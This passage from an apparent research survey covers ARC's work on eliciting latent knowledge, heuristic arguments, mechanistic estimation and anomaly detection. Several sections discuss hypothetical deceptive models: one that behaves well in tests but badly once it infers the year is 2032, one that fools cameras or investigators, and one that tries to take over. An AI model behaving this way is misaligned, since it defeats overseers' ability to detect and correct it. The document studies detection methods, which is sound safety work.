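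Research on training methods has also continued. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model, during training, how good the evaluator of each answer is. At deployment, developers would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The model would have to extrapolate to this ideal evaluator from the ones it saw in training, so the method still faces a form of the original question about generalisation. As of 2026, this branch has good benchmarks and several techniques that find hidden facts in models built to hide them, but none of these techniques comes with the guarantee ARC wanted.

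### Reasoning without proof

ARC instead looked at the reasons for a model's answers, which might distinguish a translator from a simulator even when both give the same answers. Using those reasons requires an exact account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. A proof would be the strictest kind of explanation, but proofs about large networks are out of reach. Mathematicians, however, often have good reasons to believe things they can't prove.

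Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take their main example from number theory. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many of them. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/log N. If we know of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime, we can treat the two as independent and multiply:

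P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/log N × 1/log N

There should then be about N/(log N)² pairs up to N, a number that grows without limit. For N = 1,000,000 the estimate is 5,239.

The next step is to look for connections between x and x + 2. A prime greater than 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, but x and x + 2 both do so with probability only 1/3. The same correction for 5 multiplies the estimate by 0.9375. Together, the corrections for all the primes raise the original estimate by about 32%, to 6,917. Smaller numbers are also more likely to be prime than larger ones, and allowing for this gives 8,248, compared with a true count of 8,169.

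Unlike a proof, the argument is open to revision. Applied to pairs x and x + 1, the first step again predicts infinitely many prime pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimate is the best guess given the structure noticed so far, whereas a proof has to rule out all other structure, which is far harder. In September 2026 the statistician Weijie Su used an OpenAI model to show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from 246, the bound since 2014. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the conjecture itself was still far off.

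The same reasoning applies to computations. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Nobody can analyse its output exactly, but if we treat each step's inputs as independent, the chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A neural network is also a fixed computation too complicated to analyse exactly, and researchers hope similar arguments could predict its behaviour.

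What was missing was a general procedure. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a quantity X and any number of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It differs from a program that checks proofs because it always gives an answer, even with no arguments at all, and changes it when someone points out new structure. They wanted it to have six properties:

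- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- A proof that X is at least zero can be supplied as an argument that keeps the estimate at or above zero.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- The order of the arguments, and any repetition, make no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

These requirements are harder to satisfy together than they look. Suppose an estimator always takes the midpoint of the proven range for a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also known only to be 0 or 1, so the estimator gives each of them 1/2. Its estimates add up to 2, although the four products must add up to 1.

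Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also did not expect more arguments always to improve an estimate, since a valid argument can reveal one correlation but miss another that cancels it out. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In its simplest form, if the estimator gives g as its estimate of a quantity Y, its estimate of Y − g from the same arguments should be zero. The paper did not produce an estimator that met all the requirements either.

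### From explanations back to the diamond

When the 2022 paper appeared, the Alignment Research Center called the paper's open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Center plans to apply this work to ELK through mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output when the usual explanation for it does not apply.

Suppose two cameras in the vault each show the diamond on 90% of training days. If they were independent, they would disagree on 18% of days. They never disagree, and the predictor's footage reproduces this. An explanation of the agreement would have to go through whatever in the predictor represents the diamond, since the same object causes both images. Now suppose the predictor is given a plan in which a thief feeds a false picture to both cameras. The predicted images still agree, but the explanation from training does not account for this,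 because the agreement now comes from the predictor's representation of the thief's device. A detector that registers this difference can reject the plan without identifying the device.

The 2021 reporter was supposed to answer any straightforward question about the world, whereas an anomaly detector only warns that a familiar result has an unfamiliar cause. It doesn't have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, so ontology mismatch no longer blocks it directly. But it needs a set of training cases in which the diamond really was safe, and a way to tell dangerous novelty from harmless novelty. For example, a new lamp might cause a false alarm by changing how the predictor computes the image, even though nobody has stolen the diamond. One ARC researcher counts such false alarms among the most serious objections to the plan.

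Researchers have tested the idea without a theory of explanation. In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues built four collections of texts in which several measurements indicate whether some event occurred, and tested whether detectors could find the cases where tampering had produced the good readings. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the collections but left room for improvement. In the quirky models, a detector that compared activations with those on ordinary questions distinguished Bob's untruthful contexts with a score of about 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. These detectors show that tampering can leave a detectable trace in the cases researchers have built, but they do not test ARC's formal approach because they used statistics of the activations and contained no heuristic explanation.

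### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

ARC also wanted to use explanations for low probability estimation. A model might do something catastrophic on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests would almost certainly miss this, but a widely used model could receive such an input within days. Somebody who understood how the model computed its outputs might be able to estimate the probability of the catastrophic behavior without seeing it happen.

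In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested several methods for estimating how often transformers with one, two and four layers would rank a chosen token first. They drew the inputs from simple distributions that they had defined exactly. The true probabilities, which they measured with billions of samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually have found no examples.

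Importance sampling draws extra samples from inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for the oversampling. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur counts as one-thousandth of a sample each time it appears. To find such inputs, one version used the model's gradients to choose promising tokens for each position, and the other moved from one input to the next by small random changes.

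Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations, its internal numbers, on ordinary inputs. The simpler of two versions fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then read off the probability from the tail. The other, which was closer to ARC's theory, split the final activations into two parts, assumed they were independent, and combined every first part with every second part. 65,000 samples then yield more than four billion combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if no actual sample did.

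Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which searched for examples, did better than the approach that presumed independence. This was a fair test, and the result went against the method ARC had more reason to favour. Wu and Hilton still argued for new methods, because importance sampling works only if the search can find inputs that trigger the behaviour. A model could show the behaviour only in response to an input that nobody can construct in advance, such as the solution to an unbroken code. No search would find that input, but a good enough analysis of the network might reveal that the network would respond to it.

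### How would anyone find the explanations?

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of it. He then published three posts, with ARC's support, in which he put the chance that the full plan would work at about 0%. He recalled that his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He thought the work might still produce a useful technique.

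The plan depends on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. If this is true of neural networks, developers could train an explanation alongside a model, using a loss that measures how good the explanation is, and nobody would need to be able to read the explanation. Matolcsi found the principle doubtful even in mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture is about square tables of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. It is easy to state, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but he and his colleagues could find no simple reason why it should be.

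His greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. An explanation of the network has to take this as given, or it will end up including the history of American elections. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to, it won't show whether the model does so only to gain power later. ARC needs a loss that lets an explanation assume that "Obama" follows "Barack" but requires it to account for the good behaviour.

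A network may also have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. If the loss rewards deeper explanations, the search could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the part of the explanation that concerns deception. One could restrict the search to explaining what the network itself understands, but Matolcsi doubted that this phrase has a precise meaning. It means little for the small networks that ARC was studying, which find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

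ARC had considered using a slow but trustworthy catastrophe detector to direct the search. The explanation would then cover only why the model's actions rarely set off the detector. According to Matolcsi, nobody knew how to trace the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the model.

Explanations that refer to goals create another difficulty. We expect food in a shop because its employees are competent and want to stock the shelves, and we seldom need more detail. By the same standard, "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the footage well, but it is true of both an AI that guards the diamond and one that tapes a photograph to the lens.

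One reader thought the worry about brute facts was overstated, because ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A model trained by gradient descent memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" and compresses many facts about falling objects into something more general, though no one specifies which facts to memorise and which to compress. A suitable loss for explanations might lead to the same division. Matolcsi answered that a trained model only has to predict well, whereas an explanation has to uncover scheming even when this makes it no simpler and no better at predicting, while ignoring countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance.

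A researcher at ARC replied that a formal framework for explaining networks would be valuable even if both planned applications failed. Matolcsi said that brute facts would be a problem for this goal too. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that they would be a problem for any realistic use in alignment, since developers train models on real data. The researcher still expected the problem to be easier once ARC could explain purely mathematical behaviour.

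In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC wrote that the plan had become bolder and easier to refute. ARC now intends to explain everything inside a purely computational system, so only facts about outside data can count as brute facts. For example, if losing its queen lowers a chess network's chance of beating a particular opponent by 96.2%, ARC should be able to derive that figure from the two players more accurately than by playing out a comparable number of games. ARC's matching sampling principle makes this kind of standard precise.

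The reply also dropped the idea of dividing a limited budget among things to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to learn one explanation of about the same size that covers whatever structure training produced, and to leave unstructured details to the estimator's own computation. For outside data, ARC would prefer simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it.

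This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, but the reply admitted that it makes the first step much more ambitious. ARC has also not yet tested how well the preference for simple facts would work. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the research closely enough to judge it. He had earlier said, though, that he would change his mind if a single method could explain several different networks, each trained on a different algorithmic task.

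## Beating random sampling: how heuristic arguments got a score

For its first few years of work on heuristic arguments, ARC had no standard for judging whether an explanation of a network was good enough. Its researchers wanted to estimate quantities by reasoning about the weights, but had not settled how accurate an estimate had to be or how much computing it could use. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a new goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing.

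An average output can be a very useful number. Suppose that a second program, a catastrophe detector, reads everything a model produces and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. If we treat the model and the detector as a single computation, its average output is the probability of a catastrophe. Developers who could estimate that probability cheaply could search for the kinds of input that make it highest, then adjust the weights to bring it down. Sampling won't do for rare catastrophes. (A capable model might also fool the detector, but ARC treats that as a separate problem.)

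In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it infers from its documents that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to forge a convincing set of documents from 2032, and a wrong guess about who is president might reveal the forgery. With a good estimator, the tester could fill in such details at random. Very few of the resulting documents would trigger the bad behaviour, but the estimator would not need to find one that did. It would only need to detect from the weights that bad behaviour follows when, say, three internal checks all succeed.

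### What independence is worth

ARC illustrates the possible gain with a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, we can multiply:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find a single catastrophe. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in all. That would turn up only about one example of each condition, so a precise estimate would take more runs, but still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

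The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. An estimator therefore needs an explanation of the network that reveals any dependence between such conditions, though people don't have to be able to read it.

### The matching sampling principle

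ARC's conjecture is called the matching sampling principle (MSP). Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a second random input called the context. An estimator G receives the weights, the context, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. According to the MSP, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation at most a constant number of times as long as the weights themselves, such that for every ε:

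1. G takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. G is as accurate as 1/ε² random samples, on average over contexts: E_c[(G − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. With ε = 0.01, for example, G may use about as much computation as 10,000 runs of the network. If the output has a variance of 1, G's mean squared error must be at most 0.0001, or a typical error of 0.01.

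Adding a context closes a loophole in ARC's first version of the principle, where the explanation could contain the network's average output and the estimator could just return it. Now the same explanation has to work for randomly chosen contexts, and there can be far too many of them to include an answer for each.

ARC's reason for believing the MSP is the no-coincidence principle, applied to averages. Suppose a circuit turns 100 random bits into one. A simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. Over 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a gap that large can't be an accident. Several parts of the circuit may reuse the same bits, in which case the explanation can describe the resulting correlation. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 possible settings happen to give a 1. Nothing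 explains that 49%, but the explanation can show that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, so the estimator only has to check the 1,024 settings.

The same circuit shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. If the estimator has time to check only 512 of the 1,024 settings, it has to treat the rest as even odds. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, which is only four times better than the 0.00049 for 512 random samples. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks because training gives them a lot of structure, but this expectation goes beyond the principle.

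### A requirement without a definition

Without the third requirement the principle would be trivial, since random sampling meets the other two. Yet ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Mike Winer of ARC gives the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour you have seen. The rule applies to parts of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons were correlated on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not extrapolate that correlation to other inputs.

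Winer's example, from number theory, is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If a sample of 1,000 numbers contains 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, the total is 40. Random sampling divides this total by the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated to one another, so checking one number doesn't change the estimate for the rest. It divides the same total by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004. This happens to be much closer to the truth, because mathematicians have proved that the scores balance out.

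A mechanistic method can use randomness, as Winer's estimator may when it chooses its 1,000 numbers. The two procedures can examine the same numbers and differ only in what they divide by, which suggests why a formal definition of "mechanistic" is hard to write. ARC says its researchers' opinions about which methods count as mechanistic are firm enough for the principle to guide their work. Someone outside ARC can measure an estimator's speed and error, but would need the researchers' judgement to know whether the estimator is mechanistic.

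The rule is strict because a deceptive model could behave well in tests and badly later. Sampling would extrapolate from the good behaviour in tests, whereas a mechanistic estimator would predict that it continues only if something in the weights supported that prediction.

### Finding an explanation during training

The MSP is only a claim that a suitable explanation exists. Matolcsi had asked how anyone would find one, and ARC answered with a version of the principle it calls "train and explain". For every training procedure T that turns a random seed into a set of weights, there should be an explaining procedure E that turns the same seed into an explanation. E can take at most a constant multiple of the training time. The estimator then has to be accurate on average over training runs as well as over contexts.

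The seed determines the network's initial weights and the random choices made in training. E can therefore follow every step T takes and add to the explanation as structure forms in the weights. If E took as long as T, developers would pay twice as much for training, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could learn anything from the code beyond what the program does with its inputs. Winer points out that if a network's weights could be scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case, which is a reason to follow the training instead. Developmental interpretability also studies structure as it forms, but for the benefit of human researchers.

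ARC doesn't require the estimator, G, to verify the explanation it gets from E. Suppose a training procedure tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high purely by luck. E can report this but has no compact proof of it, so G has to accept the report unchecked. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the accuracy guarantee already covers the whole process of training and explaining.

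This version turns the worry about finding explanations into a precise conjecture, but it doesn't show that the search would take a practical amount of compute. Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC in 2026, considers the search the riskier of the organisation's two main bets. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network.

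### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

ARC started with untrained networks, which have no learned structure to explain. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. These networks multiply their input by a table of weights, apply a simple function such as ReLU to each result, and repeat. Given the weights of one particular network, the researchers' algorithm estimates its average output on random inputs from a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

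Instead it follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network, using summary numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, or Gaussian, for which they are all zero. With ReLU, the version that stops at second order works as follows:

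1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0.
2. Multiply by the first table of weights, W. The list of averages μ becomes Wμ, and the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Treat each neuron's value as Gaussian and calculate its average and variance after ReLU sets negative values to zero.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the probability that one is positive and the probability that the other is.
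5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, then multiply by the last table of weights and read off the averages.

A tiny network shows where the errors come from. One neuron computes x₁ and another computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. ReLU raises each average to 0.399 and lowers each variance to 0.341. Both neurons are positive half the time, so step 4 gives a covariance of 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15, but the true value is 0.18.

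Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds these two results. The algorithm's estimate of the average, 0.798, is still exact. The sum can't be negative, so a second ReLU should leave the average at 0.798. But the algorithm treats the sum as Gaussian, a distribution that includes negative values, and estimates 0.916.

In a wide network each neuron adds up hundreds of values, so its distribution is much closer to a Gaussian. Different neurons are also weakly related. With a covariance of 1/16, which is typical at a width of 256, the approximation in step 4 is only 2% too low. The algorithm can reduce the remaining error by tracking higher-order cumulants. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K is the highest order tracked. But at width 256 a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries, and a fourth-order table has 4.3 billion. Wu and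 colleagues found a compact form for the largest table. When K is 3 or more, it makes the algorithm about n times faster without changing its answer.

Christiano and colleagues had introduced cumulant propagation four years earlier, in an appendix to their 2022 paper. A direct version doesn't keep up with sampling, because it is too crude in how it handles cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. These cumulants, the simplest of which is a variance, don't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues calculate them separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell with width. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC's researchers found these details only because they had made beating random sampling their goal.

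### Results for random networks

For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and only when the target ε² is at most about 1/n². A constant factor could still cancel the advantage at realistic widths, so they also compared the two methods' accuracy for the same number of arithmetic operations. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples.

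| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once they track fourth-order cumulants |

With four hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Sampling that spreads its inputs evenly improved on random sampling by at most about a factor of ten.

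The algorithm did even better on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeded 3, and gave the algorithm about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network would take. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its relative error was under 30%. With the same budget, sampling would usually produce no such event, and always answering zero would be more accurate than sampling. In ARC's 2024 experiments on small transformers, importance sampling had beaten the methods closest to ARC's theory. The new result is more encouraging, though it comes from networks chosen to suit the algorithm.

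Depth seriously limits this method. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements fit this. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

The reduction is also in the number of operations, not in running time. ARC acknowledges that the algorithm is often slower than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware. The published counts exclude redundant operations that the current software performs but a better program could skip.

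The largest limit is that the weights must be random. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no hidden behaviour to find. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants may matter a lot, and an algorithm that tracks only low orders would miss them. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. It learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. ARC compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update an explanation after each step of training.

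ARC has tried the same approach on other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that simplify the result after each step of a calculation to keep it from growing out of control. They roughly match sampling when counting the solutions to random logic puzzles and when estimating how much of a sphere satisfies several random constraints. They are further behind sampling on the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. At the end of 2025, ARC also reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer.

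### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Researchers at ARC spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. These networks read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each. For ARC, explaining one of them means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

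ARC judges such an explanation by comparing it with sampling and by surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. A check that had a 50% chance of coming out as it did adds one bit, and a check that had a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The total is the surprise from every check in the explanation, plus whatever surprise remains about the network's accuracy once we know the explanation.

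Some surprise is unavoidable, since training selected unusual weights. ARC therefore considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. A higher total would mean that some consequence of training was still being counted as a coincidence.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC showed that its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ between six regions of the plane. In four regions, it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, where the network has to separate nearly equal inputs, a₀ and a₁ must be almost the same, and they match to within about 1 part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated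 an error rate very close to the measured one.

| Check | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of four is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients, in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks. ARC did not separately calculate how many bits of optimisation training used, but it considers about 40 plausible and so counts the network as fully understood. The explanation also needs only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

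Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially as the network reads more inputs. One network ARC studied has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for it. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

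The next network has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest when one position is left out. This helps find the second-largest number, which is the maximum of what remains after removing the largest. With this idea ARC built a similar network by hand that is 99% accurate. This would be a respectable partial result by the usual standards of interpretability, but by ARC's it is a failure, because most of the other 11 neurons are too densely connected to analyse in the same way, and nobody could turn the findings into a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

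ARC can easily beat sampling on Wu and colleagues' random networks, which have four hidden layers and 327,680 weights, but it can't match sampling on a trained network with 432 weights. The trained network differs in having learned structure, which the approach is supposed to exploit.

ARC invited others to try, and said it would be a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched sampling on the 432-parameter network. One reader soon found a simple formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, that accounted for about 99% of the variation in the activations he studied. He had not yet examined 10 of the neurons. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone.

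A commenter there replied that his own software had already solved the 432-parameter network, but the code is private and nobody has confirmed the result. The summary he posted also gives reason for doubt, because it reports the same accuracy, 0.953019, from both the calculation and random sampling. Sampling has its own errors, so agreement to six decimal places would ordinarily require more than 100 billion samples, unless the calculation had used the same samples. As of mid-November 2026, ARC had announced no solution on its blog.

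### What ARC has set aside

Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to automatically find explanations of models trained on real data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That is a large change from the builder-and-breaker game of 2021, in which no experiment could count against the approach.

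In the intended process Winer describes, developers would watch for structure as it forms during training, turn it into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. He lists five ingredients, and progress on them has been very uneven.

| Ingredient | State in June 2026, according to Winer |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match sampling | Often far better than sampling on random problems |
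| Finding structure and turning it into advice | Many half-formed ideas, with no non-trivial case fully understood |
| Inputs from the real world | Very little concrete work so far |
| Something to align the model to | Very little recent thought |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Mostly on the back burner |

The AlgZoo networks need advice, and Winer says that continued failure to find good examples of it would be a huge red flag. Real inputs raise a different difficulty, since no amount of reasoning about weights can reveal how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Winer would measure such things. He argues that it is safe to learn about the world from samples, but not about the model, because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the outside world in this way.

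Mechanistic anomaly detection, the step that connected explanations to ELK, was supposed to reveal when the cameras showed a diamond for an unusual reason. Winer writes that nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that he can't say how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic. Christiano also still believes in it, but has spent little time on it recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

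In the meantime, Christiano suggests asking an estimator how likely it is that an investigation of the model's actions would find something horribly wrong. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, even though the calculation doesn't refer to the model's intentions. This would be a great advance, but he concedes that it fails if the model can deceive the investigators too. The thief who tapes a photograph to the camera is a simple example. To deal with such cases, ARC would have to return to the causes of what people observe.

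Winer thinks the most neglected part of the plan is the question of what to align a model to. The method needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their results, though the function can be slow and impractical. He favours an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. But an AI trained for the user's later approval could earn it by changing the user's mind instead of improving the user's situation. Winer thinks ARC's tools could help tell the two apart, but he expects it will be years before anyone can test a technique for doing so.

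## Adding people: hiring, contests and AI agents

Christiano expects AI systems to make ARC's researchers obsolete at some point, so ARC has limited time. More researchers would help only if there is work they can take over, and the same is true of the other three programmes.

All four programmes have had small teams. Wentworth and Lorell still do most of the work on natural latents. ARC's 2021 report on ELK and its 2022 paper on heuristic arguments each had three authors, and its 2026 paper on random networks had six. Author counts are only a rough guide to staff numbers, but they suggest that ARC's core has grown by only a few people in more than four years. Turner has recruited people by mentoring them on particular projects. His 2023 paper on activation addition had seven authors, and in 2025 he and Alex Cloud invited applications from new mentees. Hoogland, Murfet and a few others wrote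 the plan for developmental interpretability in 2023. Three years later, four members of Timaeus helped found Resolution, which intends to be far larger than any of these groups.

### What ARC can hand to outsiders

Winer of ARC calls building mechanistic estimators "extremely parallelizable". ARC could ask one academic to extend its work on simple networks to transformers, another to think about Turing machines, and a third to take a problem from condensed matter physics. Each would already understand one class of functions well. ARC still learns something important from every new kind of estimator, so the work would be more than routine.

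Inputs from the real world are harder to share. An estimator has to work from a limited number of examples, such as requests to a chatbot, because nobody can write down the distribution they come from. In the simplest case Winer describes, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown average. The estimator infers that average from the examples, then uses the model's weights to calculate the model's expected output. This is more accurate than running the model on each example and averaging the results.

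Within a few months, ARC went from not knowing how to approach such problems to having a list of bounded technical questions. But Winer says these questions still require too much background to give to other people, though he thinks ARC could separate out some self-contained pieces with more work. Working out what to align a model to is even harder to delegate, because it requires someone who understands both ARC's methods and the wider field of alignment, and few people do.

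### A contest with a computed score

In May 2026 ARC opened its most shareable problem to the public by announcing the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it ran with AIcrowd, a host of machine-learning competitions. Entrants had to write a program that uses a random ReLU network's weights to estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer, the same task that cumulant propagation performs.

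For the ELK prizes, ARC's researchers had read and judged 197 proposals. This time a computer ranked the entries, and AIcrowd counted arithmetic operations instead of running time so that nobody could win with faster hardware. By the time of the main rounds, the score for each network was

score = MSE × max(0.1, C/B)

where MSE is the mean squared error, C is the number of operations used and B is the budget. Lower is better. A program with an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that used half its budget would score 1 × 10⁻⁷. One that exceeded the budget would be scored as if it had answered zero for every neuron.

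The squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/C, so when the formula multiplies it by C/B, the score is the same however many samples the program takes, as long as it uses at least a tenth of the budget. To improve its score, a sampler must get more information from each sample or use less compute per sample. An analytic method has a fixed error, so it can improve its score by using less compute, down to a tenth of the budget.

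The warm-up round opened on 28 May. The next round began on 18 June and used networks four times deeper. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put that round's prizes at $50,000. The networks changed shape again for the final round.

| Round | Width × layers | Budget per network (operations) | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 68 billion | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
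| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

Phase 2 offered $80,000 for the three best scores and $20,000 for the entry that did most to advance ARC's research. Entries closed on 17 October, four weeks later than first planned. AIcrowd originally promised results for 1 October, and a participant later gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. No final ranking appears to be public yet. The public leaderboards are provisional because the final ranking will depend on a private re-run with new networks.

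### Phase 1 went to sampling

ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, meaning that they would use no sampling. The warm-up seemed to support this, since the leading entries apparently combined ARC's own third-order algorithm with small trained networks. For Phase 1, ARC chose a depth at which it knew its algorithms were weak, hoping that entrants would improve them. But the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

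Phase 1 had 311 entrants, according to *predicting a network without running* by jamesrahenry, who came 133rd. The successful samplers mostly did not choose their inputs at random. In these networks, doubling an input doubles every output, so a program can average over the input's length exactly and then only has to average over directions, which are points on a sphere.

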